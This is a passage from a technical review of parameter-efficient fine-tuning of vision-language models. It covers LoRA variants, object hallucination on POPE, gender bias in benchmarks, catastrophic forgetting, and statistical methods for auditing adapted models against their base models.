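| Rank 1, Gap-Init | 57.23% | 92.4% |

PiSSA had the highest task accuracy but only the third-best score on POPE, a hallucination test. The rank-8 adapter had the best POPE score but was 13 points less accurate than PiSSA. Choosing an adapter by task accuracy would therefore not have selected the one that did best on POPE.

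That doesn't prove that PiSSA made the model hallucinate more, because F1 also falls when a model misses real objects. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) gives full results for 17 other models. On the random questions, PaliGemma-3B had the same F1 as PiSSA, 86.9%, but answered "yes" for only 11 of 1,500 absent objects. InternVL2.5-26B had a higher F1, 94.7%, but answered "yes" for 60. Zhao and colleagues don't report the rate of correct "no" answers or which set of POPE questions they used.

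The rank-8 score is also suspiciously high. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked POPE's labels and found that 9.3% of the "yes" questions name an object that isn't in the picture, so a model loses points for answering them correctly. A model that recognised everything perfectly could reach an F1 of only about 95.0% on the random questions, or 94.3% over all three sets, even if it agreed with the original labels on every ambiguous case. The best of the 17 models averaged 90.1% over the three sets. The adapted BLIP-2 may have reached 94.8% because it was tested only on the random questions, or because it learned the patterns in COCO's labels.

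The model tested on POPE may even have trained on the test pictures. Zhao and colleagues trained their captioning models on the Karpathy split, a common division of COCO that puts about 30,500 of the 40,504 pictures in the 2014 validation set into the training data. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) describes a standard setup in which POPE takes its 500 pictures from that same validation set. If the choice was random, about 375 of them were in the captioning models' training data, along with captions that name many of the objects. The official training questions of VQAv2 use other COCO pictures, so a model trained only on those questions wouldn't have this overlap. Zhao and colleagues don't make clear which of their models they tested on POPE. The overlap would inflate every score in the table, perhaps most for adapters that fit their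 training pictures most closely.

The comparison also lacks the unadapted BLIP-2, so it doesn't show whether Gap-Init's 92.4% is an improvement, a decline or no change, or how much of the remaining error BLIP-2 already had. *DASH* (2025) calls POPE saturated for current models, because they now give few false "yes" answers and many of those come from doubtful labels.

### How bad was the baseline?

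In the main captioning results, Gap-Init has a CIDEr score of 140.59 and standard rank-1 LoRA has 98.08, a lead of about 42 points for Gap-Init. When Zhao and colleagues repeated both methods with five random seeds, the average lead was about five points. Gap-Init averaged 140.57, with a standard deviation of 1.44, and standard LoRA averaged 135.37, with a standard deviation of 7.10.

The 98.08 can't be one of those five runs, because with a standard deviation of 7.10, none of the five values can be more than about 14 points below the mean. It may come from an unusually bad run or from different settings. The VQAv2 and POPE scores for random rank-1 LoRA (15.58% and 50.1%) have no repeat runs, so they might be just as unrepresentative.

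Qwen2-VL-7B also did well at rank 1 without Gap-Init, scoring 143.67 from a random start, compared with 144.11 with Gap-Init and 142.57 at rank 8. On BLIP-2, DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of weights separately, scored 140.51 at rank 1 without an estimate of the gap. Gap-Init is still useful because its results vary less between runs, and a developer may be able to do only one run.

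Zhao and colleagues write, "Improved efficiency does not eliminate the risks inherent to pretrained models", and name biased associations and hallucination among those risks. They do not claim that their method is a safety measure, and they recommend auditing adapted models for fairness.

### Inputs missing from the training data

The classifier experiments showed that training can leave a bias alone when the new data doesn't contain the feature behind it. The same argument applies to a single LoRA layer trained by plain gradient descent. Summed over the training inputs, the gradients are:

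gradient for *A* = Σ *B*ᵀ*δx*ᵀ

gradient for *B* = Σ *δ*(*Ax*)ᵀ

Every row of the gradient for *A* is a weighted sum of training inputs, so updates cannot change *Au* for an input *u* that is orthogonal to all of them. After training, the adapter therefore adds *BA*₀*u* to the layer's output, where *A*₀ is the initial value of *A*.

If *A* starts at zero, as in Gap-Init, the adapter adds nothing, so the layer responds to *u* as it did in the base model. Any association *u* carries between a group of people and a word is unchanged.

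With standard LoRA, *A*₀ is random, so the response to *u* usually changes. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has learned to push answers towards "no". It will also push the answer for *u* towards "no" if *A*₀*u* is 0.3, but towards "yes" if *A*₀*u* is −0.3. No training input touches the part of *A*₀ that lies along *u*, so flipping the sign of that part would not have changed training, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The change may therefore make a fault worse as easily as reduce it.

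Training more weights wouldn't solve this because, as with the classifiers, full fine-tuning by gradient descent leaves the layer's response to *u* unchanged, as does a LoRA adapter with *A*₀ = 0.

The result is weaker in practice because most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If every training input points along (0.9, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves the two weights in a ratio of nine to one, and the response to (0.1, −0.9) doesn't change. Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, so the response to (0.1, −0.9) changes by 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 times the size of the step.

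Adapters in earlier layers also alter what reaches the later ones, so a picture with an unfamiliar feature may no longer arrive as *u*. Every token gives the layer another input vector, so a few hundred captioned pictures supply more vectors than BLIP-2's 2,560 dimensions, and few directions, if any, will be entirely absent. But the layer's response to a direction that barely occurs in the data will still tend to change slowly under gradient descent.

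### Is LoRA less fair than full fine-tuning?

Earlier studies had found that pruning a model, or adding noise during training to protect privacy, can reduce accuracy most for underrepresented groups. LoRA also limits what a model can learn, so there was some reason to expect it to be less fair than full fine-tuning. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on two image classifiers and two language models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance, so any difference in fairness can't be explained by LoRA producing a generally weaker model.

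Ding and colleagues found no consistent difference in fairness between LoRA and full fine-tuning. With the smaller image classifier, ViT-Base, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning at judging the age of Black people, and its error rates in classifying gender differed more between racial groups. Both differences disappeared with a stronger base model, Swin-v2-Large. In hate speech detection, the method that looked fairer could depend on the language model. LoRA's rank had little effect on fairness, even when they varied it from 1 to 4,096 in a translation task, as long as it was high enough for good translations.

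That translation task is the clearest evidence that the data matters more than the method. The models translated from Turkish, whose pronouns don't show gender, into English, where they had to choose a gendered pronoun. With both methods, the translations were balanced after training on balanced examples and strongly stereotyped after training on stereotyped ones. In the stereotyped case, Llama-2's translations were less stereotyped with LoRA.

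Ding and colleagues also found that yes-or-no questions can make comparisons of such models misleading. They asked Llama-2 such questions about the gender of the people who wrote 50,000 reviews. After full fine-tuning it answered "Yes" more than 99% of the time, and after LoRA it answered "No" 99% of the time. Rewording the questions to swap the meanings of "Yes" and "No" didn't change this pattern. The answers could be mistaken for opposite gender biases, but each model was favoring one word regardless of its meaning.

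They caution that "no evidence of unfairness does not imply evidence of fairness". They didn't test any models that answer questions about pictures, and equal fairness doesn't mean that either method removed an existing bias. Correcting a bias may also need more capacity than learning an ordinary task. *FairLoRA* (Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier study of text-only models by Das and colleagues found that LoRA approached full fine-tuning at reducing bias only as the rank increased.

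The type of adapter can matter more than its size. Taraghi and colleagues trained 235 versions of four text-only models on ordinary conversations. LoRA and IA3 (which only rescales some of a model's internal values) generally disturbed fairness less than methods that train extra prompt vectors. IA3 trains far fewer weights than a typical LoRA adapter, so training few weights doesn't seem to cause the damage.

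### Adding fairness to the loss

Sukumaran and colleagues designed FairLoRA to make an adapter's performance more even. They kept LoRA as it was and added a term to the loss:

loss = average loss + λ Σ (loss of group − mean loss of all groups)²

If three groups of equal size have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the squared differences from it add up to 0.26. With λ = 0.1, the new term changes the groups' weights in training from 0.33 each to 0.27, 0.31 and 0.41, so the worst group counts most. With λ = 1, the best group's weight becomes negative, and training would make the model worse on that group. Sukumaran and colleagues searched for the best λ between 0.01 and 100.

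The tests covered image classifiers built on CLIP and on two ImageNet-pretrained models, DINO and ViT. Waterbirds, one of the datasets, contains pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The table gives the F1 score for the class each model recognised worst, averaged over three runs.

| Base model and data | LoRA | FairLoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with the fairness term |
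|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, GeoDE | 87.2 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| DINO, GeoDE | 87.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| ViT, GeoDE | 86.8 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| CLIP, Waterbirds | 72.7 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| DINO, Waterbirds | 77.1 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| ViT, Waterbirds | 82.1 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 76.1 |

The fairness term raised LoRA's score in four of the six cases, but only the gain for CLIP on GeoDE clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning was often larger than the effect of the fairness term. On Waterbirds, LoRA scored better than full fine-tuning with all three base models. Full fine-tuning also had lower overall accuracy on that dataset, so it may have damaged useful pretrained features, as in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

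The gains may be small because the groups that the term compares in these tests are classes of object. On Waterbirds it compares land birds with water birds, but the known shortcut is the background. The high loss on land birds shown against water is therefore hidden in the average for all land birds. The difference in recognition between the two backgrounds fell from 43.9 to 37.8 percentage points for CLIP, but hardly changed for DINO and ViT. Applied to people, a term like this would need labels for the groups that the model treats differently.

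### Adapters that target neglect of the image

In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) also start from a gap between pictures and text, but they try to reduce it. An attention component computes a *query* and a *key* for every position, and the better one position's query matches another's key, the more information moves between them. In the three models Zheng and colleagues studied, image keys and text keys formed separate clusters. They suggest that queries, which the language model learned from text, match text keys better than image keys, and that the model therefore neglects the picture.

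MaLoRA adds two LoRA branches to the key matrix, one for image positions and one for text, and trains a small gate to choose between them. One loss term moves the two clusters of keys closer together. Another preserves the arrangement of the image keys so that the move doesn't distort what they represent.

After training with MaLoRA, text positions attended more to the picture in most layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which the distance between clusters alone wouldn't show. MaLoRA had the best or joint-best score on all 14 benchmarks for each of three models. Many of these benchmarks involve charts, documents or diagrams, where a model that ignores the picture is likely to answer wrongly.

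Zheng and colleagues tested the fault directly by adding irrelevant text to VQAv2 questions, and found a small improvement. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.7% correctly before adaptation, 71.8% after ordinary LoRA and 72.2% after MaLoRA. It is also unclear whether the gains come from closing the gap. On a mathematics benchmark, the full method improved the same model by 2.65 points over LoRA. Training the gate alone added 1.78 points, while only pulling the clusters together added 0.06.

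MaLoRA targets something close to a language prior, so it might reduce object hallucination. But Zheng and colleagues didn't run a hallucination or fairness benchmark, so their results can't show whether it does.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models*, counted hallucinations after four kinds of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They took 100 inputs on which LLaVA-1.5-7B had not hallucinated and checked what its adapted versions produced. On average, 13.3 of the new outputs contained a hallucination after training small extra layers, 16.0 after IA3, 16.8 after LoRA and 25.0 after prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors at the start of the input. The first three figures are too close to separate with 100 outputs, although IA3 trains far fewer weights than LoRA. Because none of the original outputs contained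 hallucinations, the test can't show whether any method also removed existing ones. It also didn't include full fine-tuning.

### Can an efficient method be a safety measure?

Training that takes little compute helps with safety in practical ways. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training LLaVA-1.5 on 960 examples of its benchmark took 18 minutes on one GPU and reduced hallucination on the held-out examples. A team that can retrain this quickly can try several corrections and test each one. LoRA also leaves the base weights intact, so removing the adapter restores the earlier model. A method such as Gap-Init may reduce the chance that a correction fails because of an unlucky random start.

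Restricting which weights train can also be part of a good correction. Obliviate trained only the output layer and did better than the same unlearning with LoRA. However, its loss targeted invented phrases, which training the same layer on ordinary captions would not have done.

Low-cost adapters make it easier to teach a model whatever the training rewards, including stereotypes. Ding and colleagues produced both stereotyped and balanced translations with the same method, using different examples. Lan and colleagues' LoRA adapters usually did better with a DPO-style loss than with plain training. In both cases the useful change was to the data or the loss, and the adapter was a way to apply it.

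An adapter can still be too small to learn its task. Sukumaran and colleagues saw performance drop in many experiments at ranks below 4, and a model that can't learn its task probably can't learn a correction either. Above that level, they found no consistent relation between rank and fairness. So when a correction fails at a moderate rank, the cause is more likely to be the training examples or the loss than the number of trainable weights.

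## Faults that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can create faults that the base model didn't have. It can make a model invent objects, answer every question in the style of the fine-tuning data, or rely on the background of a picture, sometimes even as accuracy on the new task improves. Most remedies keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model, so they tend to preserve the base model's faults along with its abilities.

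### "The airplane is 8"

*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in vision-language models, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on one image-classification dataset at a time, then tested it on that dataset and three others. They prompted the model to choose one label from a list of the possible labels, and used GPT-3.5 to check whether its answer matched the correct label.

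The experiments used two kinds of training, both with the encoder frozen. One changed only the connector, and the other also trained LoRA matrices in the language model. The table shows LLaVA-7B's accuracy after three training passes through either MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Further training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
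|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 56.7% | 34.5% |
| MNIST, connector only | 98.0% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| MNIST, connector and LoRA | 99.7% | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, connector only | 17.1% | 92.2% | 36.2% |
| CIFAR-10, connector and LoRA | 2.8% | 94.6% | 3.1% |

The gains may be inflated because the test pictures came from the datasets' training portions, but this doesn't affect the losses on datasets the model hadn't trained on.

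Many of the wrong answers were labels from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on MNIST, the model responded to a picture of an airplane with "The airplane is 8." After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, it called an airplane a butterfly. The larger LLaVA-13B developed the same fault. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 44.8% to 5.5% after LoRA fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Both models did much better before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must have caused the fault.

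When Zhai and colleagues trained only the connector, one pass through CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 34.5% to 47.3%, but two more passes removed most of that gain. With LoRA, a single pass reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy to 0.4%. They lacked the resources for full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether LoRA is better or worse than full fine-tuning.

### Lost abilities or new habits

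Some of this forgetting is a matter of wording. After training on MNIST, the model could still recognise airplanes but tended to name digits, as in "The airplane is 8". Zhai and colleagues rescored the answers by using CLIP's text encoder to find the label closest to each one, which can count that answer as "airplane". By this measure, connector training on MNIST raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.1% to 80.9%, and LoRA training lowered it only to 62.0%.

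LoRA training on CIFAR-10 did more harm. Even with the new scoring, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 44.9% to 6.1%. The model had started to give everything one of CIFAR-10's ten labels, though usually a sensible one. It labeled 95% of French bulldogs "dog" and 75% of aircraft carriers "ship".

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, measured such a habit. They trained LLaVA-OneVision to count objects and then had it caption ordinary pictures. One caption read "There are 2 photos in the photo". At each step of a caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any number. The more this probability rose, the more accuracy fell on eight unrelated benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across methods and stages of training. Training the model on a different skill afterwards restored some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that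 the counting data had not erased the underlying abilities.

A false caption misleads its reader whether it comes from a habit of answering or a lost ability. The habit should be easier to correct, because the model still has the information it needs.

### Accurate descriptions that teach a model to invent

Fine-tuning can increase object hallucination even if the training data is accurate. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training LLaVA on data written by stronger models such as Qwen3-VL, which scored 88.9% F1 on POPE. LLaVA's F1 was 85.9% before this training and lower afterwards, and it fell further as the amount of data grew. LLaVA's CHAIR score on AMBER also got worse, which suggests that it was naming more absent objects and not only missing more real ones.

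The paper's explanation is that the stronger model mentions details that LLaVA can't make out. Suppose a description correctly mentions a small mirror on a bathroom wall, but LLaVA's image vectors are the same with or without the mirror. LLaVA can then predict the word "mirror" only from the rest of the text. Training strengthens the language prior, and the model learns to add mirrors to its descriptions of bathrooms.

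### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

Adapted models can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on two CLIP models and two similar models, ALBEF and BLIP, which they used as image classifiers. For each picture, they computed a heatmap that estimates how much each area contributed to the score for the correct label. They called the evidence valid if at least half of the heatmap's total fell on the object. They then defined two measures:

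prediction trustworthiness = right answers with valid evidence / all right answers

inference reliability = right answers with valid evidence / all answers with valid evidence

Here is an invented example with 100 pictures:

| Answer and evidence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid evidence | 54 | 64 |
| Right answer, invalid evidence | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong answer, valid evidence | 36 | 16 |
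| Wrong answer, invalid evidence | 4 | 4 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and inference reliability rises from 54/90 (60%) to 64/80 (80%). Prediction trustworthiness falls from 54/60 (90%) to 64/80 (80%) because a larger share of the correct answers are based on something other than the object.

The real results followed this pattern. The averages below cover all four models on four datasets: ImageNet, CalTech-101 (a smaller collection of objects), a set of dog breeds and a set of bird species.

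| Training | Accuracy | Prediction trustworthiness | Inference reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
| New last layer, encoder frozen | 72.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% |
| CLIP's original matching loss | 81.0% | 68.0% | 81.7% |
| New last layer, encoder also trained | 81.6% | 67.0% | 83.5% |

Inference reliability rose in all 48 combinations of model, dataset and training method, so the adapted models made better use of valid evidence when they had it. Prediction trustworthiness fell in 40 of the 48 and was lowest on average when the encoder was frozen, so freezing the encoder doesn't prevent this fault. A new last layer can learn to rely on background features that the encoder already provides.

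One of the largest effects appeared when Wang and colleagues trained all of ALBEF's image encoder on CalTech-101. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96%, but judging by their figures, the share of all pictures that the model classified correctly but with invalid evidence also rose, from 18% to 49%.

In other cases, the measure exaggerates the change. After the same kind of training on ImageNet, the larger CLIP model's prediction trustworthiness fell from 87% to 83%, but the share of pictures with valid evidence fell only from 83% to 81%. The model had become more accurate on the pictures with invalid evidence too, which alone would have lowered prediction trustworthiness by about two points. Heatmaps also only estimate what a model relies on. A different way of computing them gave lower trustworthiness overall, but trustworthiness still fell after training.

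High accuracy can hide this fault because test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures. If most pictures of hats also show a person, relying on the person to detect hats improves accuracy on both sets, but the model may miss a hat on a shelf or report one on a bareheaded person. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning improved accuracy on pictures with added blur and noise. That test can't expose the fault because blur and noise leave the person in the picture.

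Training fewer weights did not preserve prediction trustworthiness in the two CLIP models, which averaged 70% before training. It fell to 54% after prompt tuning and 52% after training a small adapter that stores examples, but was 72% after training the whole image encoder.

### Which remedies limit forgetting

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in their review, *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*, and found that LoRA preserved more of the model's general ability. They adapted LLaVA-OneVision to six tasks and measured the average relative loss on general tests of captioning, visual question answering and perception. The loss was between 0.1% and 7.4% with LoRA, and between 21% and 57% with full fine-tuning, which could change all of the language model's layers. LoRA learned slightly less on an unfamiliar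 task, diagnosing heart defects from fetal ultrasound, where its F1 was 78%, compared with about 81% for full fine-tuning.

This doesn't contradict the collapse in LLaVA's accuracy after LoRA training, because that experiment compared LoRA with training only the connector and used data in which every answer had the same form. Huang and colleagues, like Girrbach and colleagues, used the same learning rate for both methods, so some of LoRA's advantage may again come from gentler training.

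Which weights are trained can matter as much as how many. Zhu and colleagues taught LLaVA-OneVision five skills in sequence, including counting, reading clocks and answering medical questions. The table shows, in percentage points, the average gain on each new skill and the change on the eight unrelated benchmarks after all five.

| Part trained | New skills | Unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
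| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward components | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward components, output matrix frozen | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention components | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Each feed-forward component has two matrices that detect patterns and an output matrix that writes the result back into the model's running vector. Freezing the output matrix prevented most of the forgetting and barely reduced learning. The researchers attribute this to a limit on how far training can shift the probabilities of words in general. Freezing was less effective in LLaVA-NeXT, which still lost 8.7 points, or 7.7 when only the attention components were trained.

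Other remedies may work only under narrow conditions. *Model-Dowser* (2026) points out that researchers typically test methods for reducing forgetting in vision-language models by training only the last layers of the language model. It found those methods weak and unstable when fine-tuning also changed earlier layers.

Reinforcement learning is another way to reduce forgetting. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven tasks in sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the correct answers, while reinforcement learning had it write its own answers and rewarded the correct ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the earlier tasks was an average of 10.4 points below its peak, compared with 2.3 points after GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

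Hallucination followed a similar pattern when the model had to reason before answering. Its POPE score was 86.6% at the start, 81.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 88.5% after GRPO. When it answered directly, ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the score (82.2% to 81.5%). GRPO normally penalizes departures from the starting model, as DPO does. Without this penalty, the POPE score with reasoning fell to 74.2%, although the model retained the seven tasks about as well. The penalty therefore seems to have prevented a new hallucination problem that scores on the training tasks would not have revealed.

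The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ordinary fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high. The training answers may also matter more than the algorithm. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it uses answers like those a model produces during reinforcement learning, to which the base model already assigns fairly high probability.

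### The same constraint protects abilities and faults

GRPO shows how a remedy for forgetting can get in the way of correction. For each question, Lai and colleagues had the model write eight answers. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong in the same format, their rewards are equal and nothing pushes the model to change. This preserves existing faults as well as existing abilities. The faults a model shows most consistently are therefore the hardest for this method to correct. A model that gives the right answer one time in ten will produce eight wrong answers 43% of the time, and a model that gives it one time in a hundred will do so 92% of the time.

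Results on the seven tasks provide some evidence of this drawback. On questions about pathology images, the base model scored only 21.8%, GRPO raised the score to 41.3%, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 62.2%. Lai and colleagues warn that preserving a model's behaviour "can also retain undesirable biases or unsafe capabilities".

Another common remedy, averaging the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, has a similar effect. Suppose the base model scores a false "yes" 2 points above "no", and fine-tuning moves it to 1 point below. If the scores depend linearly on the weights, an equal average of the two models puts "yes" 0.5 points ahead, and the hallucination returns. Zhu and colleagues found that averaging can preserve general ability well, but the right proportions depend on the task.

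More selective methods don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Learn from Downstream and Be Yourself in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPIDER, which ranks each weight by its size in the base model and by the size of its gradients on the new task. If the weight ranks higher on size than on gradients, SPIDER resets it to its pretrained value. The method therefore favours keeping large weights, whether they help the model recognise dogs or lead it to associate nurses with women. A loss aimed at the stereotype would give the weights behind it larger gradients and might allow them to change, but an ordinary task loss would not target them.

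None of these studies measured social bias before and after limiting forgetting, so the trade-off for bias is inferred from how the methods work. The evidence for hallucination is more direct, since a weaker penalty allowed more correction in the tests of DPO.

A developer can reduce the trade-off by choosing what to preserve. Obliviate, for example, made invented phrases less likely while continuing to train on correct captions. A developer can also mix old examples into the new data, leaving out those that teach the fault. In a smaller test by Lai and colleagues, adding 25% old data to ordinary fine-tuning reduced forgetting from 4.4 to 2.8 points. Forgetting was lower with GRPO, at 0.4 points, but GRPO doesn't let the developer choose which of the base model's behaviors to keep.

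## Auditing an adapted model: separating inherited faults from new ones

To tell an inherited fault from a new one, an auditor has to compare the adapted model with other models, some of which have to be trained first. LoRA makes this practical because an extra training run often takes only hours.

### Four steps

1. *Test the base model.* The questions should resemble the adapted model's intended use and cover both present and absent objects, or pictures of each group of people. If the adapter is a separate LoRA file, switching it off gives the base model.
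2. *Test the adapted model on the same questions*, with the same wording, image size and method of choosing output words. The difference shows whether adaptation changed the fault, but not where the fault came from.
3. *Repeat the adaptation from another base model*, with the same data and settings, and test that base before and after. The difference between the two adapted models measures inheritance, except for faults that both bases share.
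4. *Repeat the adaptation from the original base with rebalanced data.* For object hallucination, this could mean adding dining tables without chairs. For social bias, it could mean showing men and women equally often in each occupation. The number of examples should stay the same, so that any change comes from their content. This shows whether new data can correct the fault, which is a different matter from whether the original data caused it.

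Here are some invented results. Each figure is the rate of false "yes" answers to questions about absent objects.

| Base | Adapted | Adapted from another base | Adapted on rebalanced data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 12% | 27% | Inherited, and this rebalancing doesn't correct it |
| 30% | 28% | 12% | 14% | Inherited, but the right data corrects it |
| 10% | 28% | 27% | 11% | New, and caused by the adaptation data |
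| 30% | 28% | 27% | 26% | Both bases share the fault, or the rebalancing missed its cause |

In the top two rows, the other base model's rate before adaptation also matters. If it was 13%, that model never had much of the fault. If it was 30%, both bases started out equally bad and the adaptation corrected only the other one, which would mean the fault is harder to remove from the original base.

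The auditor should record correct "yes" answers too, in case a model has merely become more inclined to say "no".

### When two percentage points are noise

Take the invented rates of 30% for the base and 28% after adaptation, and suppose that each model answered 500 questions about absent objects. If the two models had answered separate random samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be:

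√(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 500) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 3.6, and the apparent improvement could be noise. To detect a two-point change 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 8,000 questions per model.

Using the same questions for both models can help a lot, because some questions are hard for any model and that difficulty cancels out. Only the questions on which the models disagree then matter. If adaptation corrects *b* answers and spoils *c*, the difference is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, and its standard error is:

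√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

All three cases below have the same two-point improvement on 500 questions.

| Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.7 points |
| 60 | 50 | 2.1 points |
| 108 | 98 | 2.9 points |

With 12 answers corrected and 2 spoiled, the improvement is probably real. The bottom row shows what to expect if the two models' errors are unrelated, in which case pairing their answers gains nothing. An adapted model usually shares many errors with its base, so the auditor should keep every answer, not just the totals.

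Several questions about one picture give less information than the same number about different pictures. If each picture has three questions and errors within a picture correlate at 0.2, the standard error grows by about 18%, from 2.9 to 3.4 points.

The 16-point difference between the two adapted models (28% and 12%) is much larger than its standard error of 2.5 points. But that standard error accounts only for the choice of questions, and training runs from the same base also differ by chance. If repeat runs vary with a standard deviation of three points, the standard error of the difference between one run from each base rises to about 4.9 points. The 16-point difference is still more than three times as large, but a six-point difference would not have been convincing.

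Measuring gaps between groups takes even more data. If a model is 80% accurate on 250 pictures of women and 250 of men, the standard error of the gap is 3.6 points. Unless the two models' results are paired image by image, the gap has to change by about ten points between them before the change can be distinguished from sampling noise.

### Gender tests that measure the background

Adding questions to a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues examined four photo collections that researchers use to test for gender bias: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. In all four, women and men tend to appear in different surroundings. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

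A model that answers differently for men and women might therefore be responding to tennis rackets and kitchens. To find out, the researchers changed one feature at a time by shifting the colours, changing the brightness, blacking out some of the objects or blurring the background. In a separate check, these changes didn't affect how human viewers perceived gender.

They then asked six models that answer in text the kind of question Girrbach and colleagues had used, such as "Is this person selfish?", and calculated:

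gap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women

The table shows how much the weakest version of each change altered this gap. The medians cover the 19 combinations of model and photo collection with published results, which exclude gaps that were already close to zero.

| Change to the picture | Accuracy of guessing gender from this feature alone | Median change in the gap | Largest change in the gap |
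|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 50–60% | 2% | 6% |
| Colours | 56–68% | 3% | 23% |
| 10% of objects blacked out | 71–81% | 19% | 49% |
| Background blurred | 58–66% | 20% | 175% |

Brightness is a useful control because it is only weakly related to gender in most of these photographs. Changing it hardly affected the gap, so the larger effects aren't just a result of altering the pixels. CLIP models were also sensitive to backgrounds; the weakest blur changed their MaxSkew scores by up to 43%.

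The changes also affected which models looked fairest. On the original FACET pictures, Qwen2-VL-7B had the least gender bias of the models tested, but after objects were blacked out, it had the second most. The Osaka study of CLIP encoders had found similar instability between sets of pictures.

Percentages can make these effects look larger than they are. If the gap grows from 0.6 to 1.65 percentage points, it has increased by 175%, but the model still treats men and women almost alike. Black patches are also unusual in photographs, so, as with POPEv2, the model may be reacting in part to the patch itself.

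Hirota and colleagues think building a test without such confounding features is infeasible, because nobody can label and balance them all. They recommend reporting each bias score with how much it changes on average when the pictures change. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and a change of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and a change of 50%.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A 50% change takes the smaller gap to at most 0.045, and a 10% change takes the larger one to at least 0.045, so the second model is never more biased than the first. The first has a more stable score, but what it shows more reliably is a larger bias. They also suggest a combined score:

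combined score = bias × (1 + α × change)

With α = 1, the formula gives 0.055 for the first model and 0.045 for the second, which contradicts their ranking. It matches their ranking only if α is above 2. Reporting the two numbers separately is better.

An auditor of an adapted model can also run the altered pictures through the base model. If blurring the background changes the gap by 10% in the base model and 60% in the adapted one, the training has probably taught the model to rely on backgrounds. Accuracy could also have risen, as it did in the classifiers that gave right answers from the wrong part of the picture.

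### Tests that work without the picture

Some tests of vision-language models hardly depend on vision. In *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran several bias tests with and without the pictures. In VLStereoSet, a model chooses between captions, some of them stereotypical. Without the picture, models chose the stereotype about 50% to 60% of the time. Adding the picture lowered this by only about five points in three of the four models. On PATA, where models must also pick the right caption, the pictures either made no difference or lowered performance.

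Tests like these can still reveal a bias in the language model, as blank images did for LLaVA-1.5. But a good score is only weak evidence of how the model treats people in images.

Portraits were more useful for telling models apart. Sasse and colleagues used CelebA and UTKFace, a collection of faces labeled by age, race and gender, to compare LLaVA-1.6 with the CLIP model that supplies its encoder. LLaVA's F1 was about 30 points higher than CLIP's for race and 20 points higher for age. Its fairness score was often, but not always, better. On the same photographs, LLaVA judged age more fairly than CLIP between races but less fairly between men and women.

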